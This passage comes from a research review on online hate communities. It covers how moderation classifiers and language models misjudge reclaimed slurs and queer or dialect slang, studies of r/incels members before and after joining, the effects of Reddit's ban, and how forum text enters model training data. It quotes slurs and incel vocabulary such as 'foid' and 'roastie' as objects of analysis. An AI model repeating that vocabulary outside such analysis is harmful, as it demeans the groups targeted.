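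The models would be risky to use on individuals. In a hypothetical subreddit with 1,000 regulars, 100 of whom have commented on r/conspiracy, a model that is right about 87% of each group would flag 87 of the 100, but also 117 of the other 900. Most of the people it flagged would never have commented on the forum. Corso and colleagues warn against using such profiles to remove content or ban people, because the profiles describe inferred traits, not harmful acts.

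### Slurs that members use for themselves

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have taken over for their own use. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, as with "queer", the word becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, it expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable from anyone else. The same sentence can then be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it, but a classifier is usually given only the sentence.

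In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the groups concerned to judge such sentences. (The study is unrelated to the *IYKYK* work on incel vocabulary.) It covers 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word for women and the f-word for gay men. The 21 annotators came from the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and each chose a slur that targets a group they belong to. They said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and who it was aimed at. They also said whether they would want the post reported as hate speech if its author was a member of the group, and if the author was an outsider.

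Members often disagreed with each other. No question scored above 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post joking that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense.

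Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest other reasons. One trans interviewee said the f-word had been reclaimed mainly by gay men who aren't trans, and so regarded it as another group's word. Another distinguished two spellings of the n-word, one ending in "-a" that Black people commonly reclaim and one ending in "-er" that more strongly signals malice.

The researchers then compared the annotators with Perspective, the Google tool that Rajadesingan and colleagues used on political forums. For each post, they measured the gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post. If two of six annotators would report a post that scores 0.75, the gap is 0.42. The table gives the average size of the gap and the annotators' agreement on whether the slur was reclaimed.

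| Slur | Agreement on reclaimed use (alpha) | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.096 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.025 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word are close to what members would want if an outsider had written the post, but far from what they would want for a fellow member. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. The posts it misjudged most included one saying that someone had "DOUBLED DOWN" and another about being drunk with friends. Perspective made a different kind of mistake with the f-slur, which is also British slang for a cigarette, when it gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 at once.

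These gaps can't show how often Perspective makes such mistakes on a real platform, because the researchers chose posts that another classifier had rated as either highly toxic or not toxic. Nearly half the posts also come from DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers.

### When there is no right answer to match

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts: four general models, including GPT-4o, and four built for moderation. They treated the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly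 every score was below zero.

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, but the annotators' disagreement makes this hard to establish. The annotators agreed most about reclaimed use of the b-word and no better than chance about the n-word, and the systems' results follow the same order. When annotators agree no better than chance, a majority vote of six is close to random, and even an excellent reader would seldom match it. The comparison therefore can't show whether the systems misread Black users or whether the text alone is not enough to identify reclaimed use.

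Other results don't depend on the majority vote being right. WildGuard, a system designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed and almost all the others. Google's ShieldGemma raised its F1 score for reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is allowed. But the statement lowered its estimated likelihood of a violation for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so the model had mostly become more lenient and missed more real abuse.

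All eight systems are older than today's leading models, which might pick up more from context, such as a quoted song lyric. But even the newer models couldn't tell who wrote a one-line post from the post alone.

An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), focused on queer writers. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether short posts containing LGBTQ+ slurs were harmful, once as if a member of the group had written them and once as if an outsider had. The researchers then tested five language models. For posts by members, no model's precision exceeded 0.4, so at least six in ten of the posts each one flagged were harmless in the annotators' view.

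### Harmless slang

Slurs are an extreme case, and most queer slang contains none. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500 slang terms from glossaries and Wiktionary, then searched film subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts for sentences containing them. Most of the 197,958 sentences used a word in its ordinary sense, as with "mother" or "read". A language model filtered these out imperfectly, and the researchers checked 5,973 of the rest by hand. They published 3,405 sentences that used a term in its queer sense and were judged harmless.

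Thirty-three volunteers from queer communities checked about 12% of the collection, including at least one sentence for nearly every term. They mostly agreed with the main annotator about what a word meant and whether a sentence was harmful. Their agreement on whether a sentence's author belonged to the group was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Because every published sentence is supposed to be harmless, any that a classifier flags as toxic is a false alarm. One classifier, used to filter the Dolma collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.81% of the sentences. Another, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implied hatred, flagged 31.16%. A platform using the second classifier would flag about four times as many of these sentences as one using the first.

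Classifiers flag some harmless text of every kind, so the overall rates don't establish a bias against queer slang without rates for a similar collection of other slang. The results for single terms are more revealing. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, along with some terms that contain no slur, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family" (performers who support each other). Both come from drag culture, where Black and Latin American performers coined many of the terms. "Cunty" is a compliment in queer slang, and Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers react to the misogynistic word inside it.

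### A test built from a survey of the people affected

A predefined test can also start from a community's own account of what harms it. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them personally, asking separately about gender identity, sexual orientation and the combination of the two. Earlier benchmarks had taken their stereotypes from crowdworkers or volunteers from the general public. Some treated being queer as a single yes-or-no attribute, and others were built on the assumption that the same stereotypes harm everyone in the community.

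The researchers read all the answers and extracted 182 descriptions, such as "faking their identity". They inserted these into 11 sentence templates with names, pronouns and nine identities, which gave 45,540 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the identity:

- No one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity.
- No one likes cisgender people because they are faking their identity.

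"Cisgender" means not transgender. For each sentence, the test adds up the log probabilities a language model gives to the words the two sentences share. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about LGBTQ+ people comes out as more probable, so an unbiased model scores 50.

Twenty models from 2018 to 2022 averaged 66.5, meaning they preferred the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people about twice as often as the same claim about others. The averages ranged from 60.0 for "queer" to 75.9 for asexual people, whom a test with a single category for queer people can't examine separately. A single score can also hide large differences between groups. A medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 55.8 overall, among the lowest of all the models, but 97.3 on asexual people and 27.2 on transgender people.

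A score of 27.2 seems to show a bias in favour of transgender people, but it might instead reflect the comparison word, since writers use "cisgender" mostly in discussions of gender identity. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what scores below 50 mean. They also didn't run the older benchmarks on the same models, so the study can't show how many of these biases those benchmarks would have missed.

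The survey's respondents were mostly American and fairly young, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. A survey of a community still reaches only some of its members, and this one missed many of those whose slang the classifiers scored most harshly.

Felkner and colleagues also trained 16 of the models further, either on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or on about the same number of sentences from Twitter. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 for models trained on the news and to 49.5 for those trained on the tweets. They take this as evidence that a community's own words are more useful than reports about it. That is a reasonable guess, but they found the tweets by searching for hashtags and anti-trans bill numbers, so they don't know how many of the people who wrote them were queer.

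### Fair about a group, poor at its language

A model could treat queer people fairly by WinoQueer's measure and still handle their slang badly. Veloso and colleagues tested this with small models, each trained on one of 25 mixtures of text. They measured how well each model predicts the sentences in SLAyiNG, in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction.

Models with less bias on WinoQueer tended to be worse at predicting queer slang (a correlation of −0.34). Veloso and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text about queer people has also been trained on more insults about them. But with only 25 mixtures, the 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.07 (p = 0.09), so there may be no such trade-off. The result better supports the weaker claim that a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

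The differences between subcommunities were more consistent. Every model was worse at predicting slang from nonbinary and drag communities than from the others. Every model was also worse with slang from Black and Latin American communities than with slang that the glossaries didn't link to any ethnic group.

### Comparisons that change more than the dialect

To test whether a system penalises a community's language, an auditor needs something to compare it with. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) shows how the obvious comparison, the same message in standard English, can go wrong. It examines a collection of tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by crowdworkers. A well-known audit by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used these pairs and found that language models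 associated the originals with less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

The crowdworkers were instructed to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and replace the n-word, but to keep other swear words. They removed some of those too, and in more than 10% of the pairs, the rewritten version contains less swearing than the original. One original tweet tells someone to "swerve", and the rewritten version asks them to stop in the polite phrasing of a business letter. If a model responds worse to the originals, the cause could be the dialect, the swearing or the informality, and the pairs don't distinguish between them.

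This weakens one kind of evidence for dialect bias but doesn't show that the bias is absent. Harvey and colleagues instead generated questions in several dialects and put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Its answers were worse for questions in less privileged dialects of English, and typing errors made the difference larger.

Even a careful rewriter would have trouble with reclaimed slurs, because replacing the slur removes what the auditor wants to test, and keeping it leaves the hardest part of the sentence unchanged. The annotators in the slur studies avoided this problem by judging the same text under two assumptions about its author.

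False alarms also affect communities not defined by a protected attribute. Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Needling Through the Threads*, gave ten Reddit moderators a tool that highlights comments with high Perspective scores. Eight liked the highlighting, but six said their community's language made automatic detection difficult. A moderator of a gaming forum said "toxic" phrases can be praise there, and a moderator of a sports forum said the tool wrongly flagged emotional talk about matches as hostile.

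These are the impressions of a few people, and Liu and colleagues didn't count the errors. Their tool lets moderators raise the score at which it highlights a comment, which would reduce false alarms on a rowdy forum. But if a phrase is praise in one comment and an insult in the next, both comments may get the same score, in which case no threshold would separate them.

### Whose judgement counts

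Members of a hostile forum could defend themselves with the same argument. Incels, for example, could say that "foid" is simply their word for a woman and that outsiders who call it hateful don't understand the community. It isn't obvious why gamers and gay men may decide what their own words mean but incels may not.

The main difference is whom the words are about. A gay man who uses the f-slur for himself and his friends is talking about people who, like him, could be insulted with it. An incel who writes "foid" is talking about women, who are outside the group and can't join incels.is to object. A community's consent can excuse only what its members say about each other, because outsiders never agreed to it. The same reasoning covers the gaming example, where the person praising and the person praised both belong to the forum.

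The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Members of a group can use a slur to demean each other, and incels who rank themselves by ethnicity harm other men who read the rankings. People can also disagree about who belongs to a group, as the trans interviewee's view of the f-word shows. Readers often can't tell who wrote a post. Software could try to guess an author's identity from other posts, but Chance and colleagues reject this because it would support surveillance of the people it is meant to protect.

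It helps to separate what a word means from the harm it does. A forum's members know best what its words mean, even if outsiders find the forum repellent. A panel of women recruited from the general public would not know what members of The Red Pill mean by "plate". Once the women have learned the meaning, however, their opinion on whether the word is demeaning should count for more than that of the men who use it.

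The people a post describes can't have a veto either. Some believers would call any harsh criticism of their scripture harmful, and on r/atheism that would forbid the forum's main subject. Someone has to set a general rule, such as allowing attacks on doctrines but not on believers, and on most platforms the company will set it. The people affected will also disagree among themselves, as the annotators did. An auditor who reports that four of nine women objected to a post, and under which assumption about its author, gives the company more information than a majority label, which hides the split.

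This also limits what we can conclude from the success of local models in the conspiracy study. Those models were fitted to each subreddit's style, but their labels were based on whether a person had ever commented on r/conspiracy, which the subreddit didn't control. A toxicity classifier trained on the comments that one forum's moderators remove would get its labels from those moderators. On r/incels, it would have learned to treat contempt for women as normal and an outsider's complaint about it as a violation.

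Chance and Chang recommend that people, not software, review posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking, and that communities help write the policies. Members of a gaming or queer forum can do most of the reviewing and policy writing themselves. But when a forum mainly discusses people outside it, a policy written by its members alone would leave out the people it could harm most.

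## Members of r/incels before and after joining: the evidence on radicalisation

The most active members of r/incels wrote more toxic comments elsewhere on Reddit after they joined than before, according to *The Radicalization Pipeline*, a 2026 study by Bertani, Ratkiewicz and two colleagues. But even before joining, they were more toxic than people who never joined. The forum may have changed its members, attracted people who were already hostile, or both.

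### Language, beliefs and violence

Radicalisation is the process by which a person adopts an extreme ideology, which sometimes leads to violence. Adopting a group's language, adopting its beliefs and acting violently are separate steps. A visitor can write "foid" as a joke, and a believer in the black pill can reject violence, as many incels do in surveys. An archive of comments records only language, so researchers who rely on one have to infer beliefs and learn almost nothing about violence.

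Incels describe a process that starts before they find a forum. *Why I Took the Blackpill*, by Golbeck, Chen and Leitch, analyses posts in which incels explain how they came to their views, and arranges the themes in four steps: worries about appearance, social isolation and psychological problems; a search for someone or something to blame; radicalisation; and life afterwards. These accounts are useful, but their writers had already accepted a theory in which looks determine a man's whole life, so they could be expected to begin with their looks whatever had actually happened.

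### 195 heavy users

Bertani and colleagues used Reddit's archive instead of relying on memory. They collected 54,328 posts, which start threads, and 732,377 comments from r/incels, dated January 2014 to November 2017. They kept only the 195 people who had written at least one post and had commented there at least four times a month in at least five different months. The researchers then gathered what these people had written in 5,009 other subreddits before and after their first contribution to r/incels.

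They scored toxicity with Perspective and detected hate speech with HateBERT, a language model further trained on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities. They also used GPT-3.5 to sort the subreddits into ten subjects.

| After joining r/incels | Posts elsewhere | Comments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | rose (p = 0.005) | rose (p < 0.001) |
| Share classified as hate speech | rose (p = 0.04) | fell (p < 0.001) |
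| Share on social issues | up 85% | up 58% |
| Number per year on social issues | more than doubled | more than tripled |

Hateful comments fell, and these people wrote about 19 comments for every post, so by this measure most of what they wrote became less hateful. That is hard to reconcile with a simple account of radicalisation. The rise in hateful posts is also the weakest of the four results on toxicity and hate speech. Its p-value of 0.04 is above the 0.0125 cut-off set by the usual correction for four tests.

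Bertani and colleagues suggest that members may have begun to express hatred in subtler or coded ways in their comments. That is plausible, since neither Perspective nor HateBERT is likely to recognise "toilet" as a word for a woman. If members did begin to write this way, the scores would understate how much they changed. The researchers also searched for words from Klein and Golbeck's incel lexicon. Comparing the results from before and after members joined could test this explanation, but the researchers report them only as part of a classifier.

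### What else could explain the rise

The study did not follow a matched group over the same years. Its comparison group is 293,098 people who took part in the same discussions as future members but never joined r/incels. For this group, the study reports only one average for toxicity and one for hate speech, not separate before and after figures. The years covered include the 2016 US election campaign, when many people who had never heard of incels probably also wrote more about social issues.

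The rise in toxicity could also come from how the researchers chose the 195 members, who qualified by staying active on r/incels for months. They are about 1% of the 17,859 people who had posted there, according to a count by Schmitz and colleagues, whose study appears below. Suppose some people who tried the forum were becoming angrier for other reasons and the rest were calming down. If those becoming angrier stayed and the others left, a study of those who stayed would find rising toxicity even if the forum had influenced nobody.

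A change of subject can also raise average toxicity. Suppose 10% of a man's comments on gaming forums are toxic, and 30% of his comments on political ones. If the political share of his comments rises from 20% to 40%, his overall rate rises from 14% to 18%, although he is no ruder in either place. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bertani and colleagues also found higher toxicity within most of the ten subjects. But each subject covers very different forums; social issues, for example, includes what they call the most radicalised communities. Some of the 85% rise may therefore come from members moving to other extreme forums rather than to ordinary political discussion.

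### Predicting who will join

Bertani and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise future members from what they wrote before joining. The best, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.895 and an AUC of 0.951, which means it would score a randomly chosen future member higher than a randomly chosen other user about 95% of the time. The researchers suggest that features of this earlier writing could support early interventions with people at risk.

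Those scores come from balanced samples, in which half the people were future members. Precision, the share of flagged people who really were future members, was 0.913. Recall, the share of future members whom the classifier flagged, was 0.887. With equal groups, these two figures determine how often it wrongly flagged the others:

false alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) = 0.887 × (1 / 0.913 − 1) ≈ 0.0845

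An error rate of about 8.5% sounds low, but the data contain about 1,500 non-members for every member.

| | Future members | Other users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 195 | 195 | 173 | 16 | 91% |
| Everyone in the data | 195 | 293,098 | 173 | about 24,800 | 0.7% |

About one in 144 flagged people would be a future member. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. A platform could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the 173. Counting people who joined r/incels only briefly would make the target group larger, but the researchers didn't test the classifier on them.

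Even the balanced scores may be too high, because the two groups differ in how much they wrote. The non-members contributed about two comments each to the data, while the 195 members wrote about 2,700 each, including those written after joining. Someone with hundreds of comments has more chances to use a word from the incel lexicon than someone with two. One group of features, which includes the number of people who had commented earlier in a thread, gave an F1 score of 0.847 by itself. Those features have no obvious connection with misogyny, so the classifier may partly be detecting differences in how the researchers collected the two samples.

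The same difference affects Bertani and colleagues' evidence of social influence. Future members shared threads with each other more often than non-members did, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that these users drew one another in. But heavy commenters would share threads more often anyway, as would people with similar interests. The researchers acknowledge that sharing a thread isn't enough to establish influence.

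### Following matched users

Schmitz, Muric and Burghardt (2022), in *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users*, include the comparison group that the newer study lacks. They studied people who joined r/incels, r/fatpeoplehate or one of two racist forums, all of which Reddit later banned. They matched each person with someone who hadn't joined but had a similar account age, vote total and activity level, and had posted in similar subreddits.

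They also made a separate list of hate words for each forum. Software picked out the 300 words most distinctive of the forum, and the three researchers kept those they judged likely to be hateful. The list for r/incels could therefore include in-group insults such as "roastie", a derogatory word for a woman, which a general detector might miss. They measured these words as a share of everything a person wrote outside the forum.

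Their method, an interrupted time series, fits straight lines to the share of hate words before and after the day of joining:

hate = b₀ + b₁t + b₂M + b₃J + b₄tM + b₅tJ + b₆MJ + b₇tMJ

Here t is the number of days since joining, M is 1 for members and 0 for their matches, and J is 1 from the day of joining onwards. On that day, the members' line jumps by b₃ + b₆ from a level of b₀ + b₂, so the relative increase is (b₃ + b₆) / (b₀ + b₂).

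The increase was 30% for r/incels, 38% for r/fatpeoplehate, and 40% and 3% for the two racist forums. The matched users didn't change. However, joiners' use of hate words had already been rising before they joined, and it declined afterwards. Among r/incels members, it was 25% higher 310 days after joining, at the end of the period studied, than 310 days before.

Hate words were rare in what members of r/incels wrote outside the subreddit. They made up 0.029% of the words, or about three in 10,000, among members who stayed on Reddit for more than a year after joining, and 0.083% among those who left within a year. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the most hateful users left or Reddit banned them, not because the rest became less hateful.

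Schmitz and colleagues conclude that joining caused the jump. The comparison with matched users makes it unlikely that events affecting all of Reddit were responsible, but it can't rule out events in a member's own life. People choose when to join, so a man might first post on r/incels on the day a woman rejects him and write angrily about women elsewhere that same week. The researchers matched people on activity, not on hate speech, so the members started from a higher level of hate speech. Some members had probably read the forum before posting, which could explain the earlier rise. If so, the forum began to influence them before the study's starting point, and the jump would leave out part of that influence.

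The results are stronger evidence that members adopted new vocabulary than that they adopted new beliefs. Even their vocabulary depended on the audience, and outside the forums they used less insider slang, fewer of the most offensive words, and relatively more of the milder insults.

### Joining the wider manosphere

Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand (2022), in *Making a Radical Misogynist*, matched people by how hostile their writing was. They began with 12,700 Reddit users who had each written about feminism at least 20 times between January 2015 and August 2020. They scored these users each month on eight warning signs that software can estimate from text, including anger, grievance and fixation on a subject. The signs came from checklists that professionals use to assess the risk of extremist violence. They then compared each person who joined one of 50 manosphere subreddits with someone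 who never joined but whose scores had followed a similar course until then.

After joining r/incels, members wrote about feminism 65% more than matched users did. They also wrote 24% more toxic posts and comments and used 19% more angry words. Grievance rose by only 4%. Habib and colleagues stress that they don't use these signs to identify radicalised individuals.

Unlike the work of Schmitz and colleagues, the analysis behind the 24% figure appears to include comments written inside the manosphere. A person who joins an anti-feminist forum will mention feminism more, almost by definition. Including these comments could also explain the rise in toxicity, because people on political forums match the local tone without changing how they write elsewhere. Repeating the analysis without the manosphere comments would show how much of the 24% remains.

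Their results on conversations outside the manosphere avoid part of this problem. They identified 1,325 especially active members with high scores on the warning signs, and examined users these members had replied to in other subreddits. Those users later used 25% more angry words than their matches and wrote 7% more toxic comments. People don't choose who replies to them, so this is somewhat better evidence of influence than joining is. But the active members chose whom to answer and may have picked people who were already arguing about women.

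### From anti-feminist forums to the far right

Another concern is that the manosphere leads people to other extreme movements. Mamié, Horta Ribeiro and West (2021), in *Are Anti-Feminist Communities Gateways to the Far Right?*, examined whether commenters on Reddit and YouTube moved from anti-feminist communities to the alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement. They selected people who had commented in anti-feminist communities but not alt-right ones in a given period, then counted how many of those still active in later years commented in alt-right communities.

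About 24% of people who commented in men's rights subreddits in 2017 and were still active in 2018 commented in alt-right subreddits that year, compared with 5% of users of gaming subreddits. Incels on Reddit started commenting in alt-right subreddits at a similar rate to the other manosphere groups. On YouTube the differences were smaller, and incels were less likely than some other groups to start commenting on alt-right channels. Of people who commented on channels for Men Going Their Own Way between 2013 and 2015, 25.1% later commented on alt-right channels, compared with 15.2% of those who started on incel channels.

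Mamié and colleagues avoid calling the gaming users a control group, because they don't claim that anti-feminist forums caused users to move into alt-right communities. Gaming users may care less about politics, so people who argue about politics on ordinary forums would be a fairer comparison. Such people might also wander into an alt-right subreddit, and some would go there to object. The study suggests that users can make this move without recommendation software, because it was more common on Reddit, where people mostly choose their own forums, than on YouTube.

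### Hostile people and hostile places

Evidence from political forums gives reason to doubt that a hostile forum changes how its members behave everywhere. Rajadesingan and colleagues found that newcomers adjusted only to the forum they had joined. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) reports that regular users also changed their behaviour between forums. Regulars of the alt-right forums, which were among the most toxic in the study, wrote differently elsewhere. Regulars of left-wing and socialist forums became more toxic when they posted outside their fairly polite home forums.

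Some people are also more hostile than others wherever they comment. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, analysed comments by 6.3 million Reddit users. They classified subreddits as partisan if their users leaned strongly left or right, and as nonpartisan if their users were about equally mixed. Among roughly a million people who commented in both kinds, a person's toxicity in one correlated with their toxicity in the other at 0.47, or at 0.60 among those with at least 20 comments in each. In discussions unrelated to politics, people who also commented in partisan subreddits were more toxic than people who didn't.

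These findings are compatible. A correlation of 0.47 means that a person's toxicity in one setting accounts for about 22% of the variation between people in the other, which leaves ample room for people to adjust their behaviour to the setting. Someone can be ruder than most people everywhere and still be ruder on one forum than on another.

Mamakos and Finkel also tested whether people learn toxicity in partisan forums and carry it elsewhere. They compared each person's nonpartisan comments over time and found that previous partisan activity explained less than 0.1% of the variance in toxicity. They take this as evidence against such learning. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the toxicity of single comments varies widely for other reasons. If toxic comments rose from 5% to 6.2% of what people write, the same 24% increase that Habib and colleagues found, and half the comments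 came from before the change, the change would explain only about 0.07% of the variance between comments. The test could miss an increase that a moderator would consider important. The study also covers partisan forums in general, and a forum devoted to hating women may affect people differently.

The evidence that r/incels attracted people who were already more hostile is stronger than the evidence that it changed them. Studies by Bertani and colleagues and by Schmitz and colleagues both found that future members scored higher than others before joining. The forum probably had some influence on members' vocabulary, since their use of its hate words jumped when they joined. How much their beliefs changed is still unknown.

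### Designs that could separate selection from influence

Randomly assigning people to join an incel forum would give the clearest evidence, but it would be unethical. A better observational study could combine the strengths of the existing ones. Researchers would match joiners with non-joiners on the level and trend of their hate speech, their interests and their activity. They would follow both groups for the same months, include people who left soon after joining, and exclude everything written inside the forum.

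If everyone in a comparison has joined, the choice to join cannot explain the differences between them. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) compares newcomers whose first post received a reply with similar newcomers whose first post received none. Hateful subreddits had more attacks and negativity than others, and newcomers who encountered this hostility were less likely to keep posting. Hostility can therefore limit a forum's growth. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) refines the design with 16,513 matched sets of three newcomers from 104 hate subreddits. In each set, one newcomer received no reply, one received a reply opposing the hate speech, and one received some other reply.

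Both studies measure whether newcomers stay, but researchers could use the same comparisons to test whether newcomers use more hate words elsewhere. If those who happened to be welcomed warmly changed more than similar newcomers whom everyone ignored, the forum's influence would be a more convincing explanation. Because people choose whom to answer, researchers would still need to match newcomers on what they wrote.

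Reddit's ban of r/incels offers another way to test the forum's effect, because some people were presumably about to join at the time. Researchers could look for users whose language and interests were changing in the same way as those of earlier joiners, but who reached that point just after the ban. If they were later less hostile than people who had joined before it, the forum probably made its members more hostile. Some of the later users would have found another incel forum, which would make the difference smaller.

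None of these designs measures belief, which would require surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before they join. These designs also would not detect a forum's influence on people who read it without posting.

### What the ban changed

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues compared the last 120 days of r/incels with the first 120 days of incels.co, the independent site now at incels.is. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the ban of 7 November 2017 and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on each side of the ban. The figures below are calculated from their published coefficients.

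| Per day | At the ban, on Reddit | Just after, on the new site | 120 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People posting for the first time | about 225 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Active users | about 960 | about 180 | about 290 |
| Posts and comments | about 4,800 | about 2,200 | about 4,700 |

After the ban, the community's new site attracted far fewer newcomers, probably because people could no longer come across it while browsing Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also conclude that the ban reduced the number of posts, but the daily total had nearly returned to its previous level within four months. In that time, members wrote about 411,000 posts and comments on the new site, compared with 358,000 on r/incels in the 120 days before the ban.

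The new site had fewer users but was busier per person, mainly because the most active members of r/incels were the ones who moved, rather than because the ban made members more committed. The 286 people identified by their use of the same name on both sites had averaged 320 posts and comments each on Reddit, compared with 20 for all users of r/incels. After the move, their typical activity fell by about 30%.

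The share of highly toxic posts did not change significantly after the move, although the 286 members used about 10% more hostile words. An earlier study by an overlapping team found higher average toxicity on the independent site, but the difference may have developed after the first four months. The increase was clearer in the r/The_Donald community, which moved to its own site in 2020. Among people with the same name on both sites, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%.

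These figures leave out members who moved to r/Braincels, so the incel community shrank less than the table suggests. Studies of Reddit's 2015 bans, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise, followed people who stayed on Reddit and found that they used much less hate speech afterwards. A ban can therefore improve Reddit while doing little to change the most committed members, who continue elsewhere. Reddit could reduce this problem by banning communities earlier. r/incels was still growing quickly when it closed, so an earlier ban would have left fewer people to move.

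### Recent official assessments

*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025. Security services most often ranked jihadist terrorism as the top threat, followed by right-wing extremism. They don't treat misogynist extremism as their main terrorist threat. The review also describes increasingly blurred boundaries between ideologies, which makes it harder to count attacks by cause. Bertani and colleagues cite a European Parliament briefing from March 2026 as evidence that incel communities are also appearing on mainstream platforms such as X.

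Some police forces use the category "mixed, unclear, unstable" extremism for people who worry them but don't fit one ideology. Tibby (2026), in *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism*, describes a 2025 study of such cases from the perspective of the New Zealand Police. The people in the category had no common motive, and more than half had moved out of it within twelve months as new information emerged. So a label based on early signs was often provisional, even when police had looked into the individual. They couldn't look into each of 25,000 people flagged by software.

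The only thing these people had in common was contact with extremist communities online. But such contact is not a good predictor of violence, because far more people have it than ever come to the attention of the police. Tibby asks whether counter-terrorism agencies should handle these cases at all. The British Commission for Countering Extremism had similar doubts about incels after its survey.

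## Language models trained on forum text, and the route to discrimination

Developers also use forum posts to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, so along with grammar and facts, it can pick up how a community writes about women or Muslims. A bias from one forum could then affect people who have never visited it, for instance if an employer used the model to sort job applications. Researchers have tested several parts of this route, mostly in separate experiments.

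### How forum text reaches a model

Most training text comes from web crawls, which copy public pages in bulk. Few leading companies publish their training data, so the clearest figures are for open models. In Dolma 3 Mix, the main training collection for the open model Olmo 3, 76% of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, according to *SwaFlow* (2026). A crawl can contain forum threads, pages that quote them and news stories about them, but the 76% figure doesn't show how much of the text they make up.

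Other datasets take text from Reddit directly, often from Pushshift, a large archive of its posts and comments. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes how one team searched the archive's March 2023 copy for discussions related to the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as academic questions and answers. A model trained on the rewritten text scored 0.66 on MMLU, compared with 0.62 for one trained on Reddit text that had not been rewritten. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of questions and answers made from Reddit text, which made up 5.9% of the data in a later stage of that model's training. Rewriting probably removes most of a forum's slang and insults, but it could preserve an assumption by restating it as a fact.

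Some general-purpose resources that auditors use for comparison also contain forum text. The 2024 training data for the GloVe embeddings includes 68.9 billion tokens from Reddit, according to *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025). An auditor who uses embeddings trained on that data as the mainstream baseline for a subreddit would partly be comparing Reddit with itself.

Older models are less directly connected to forum text than some reports suggest. The Reddit-based dataset described in GPT-3's paper consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not their comments, though comments could still have reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl. VentureBeat presented the King's College London searches as a warning about GPT-3 on the grounds that developers often train such models on Reddit data.

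Reddit also sells AI companies access to its content. According to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), the company was debating in July 2026 whether to renew a $60 million agreement with Google, whose AI search was taking traffic from Reddit. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new licences with its quarterly results. Ending a licence wouldn't remove Reddit text from existing models or from archives that developers already have.

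None of these figures shows how much r/TheRedPill or incels.is text any particular model was trained on. So researchers who want to know how a community's text affects a model train one on that text.

### GPT-4chan and the truthfulness score

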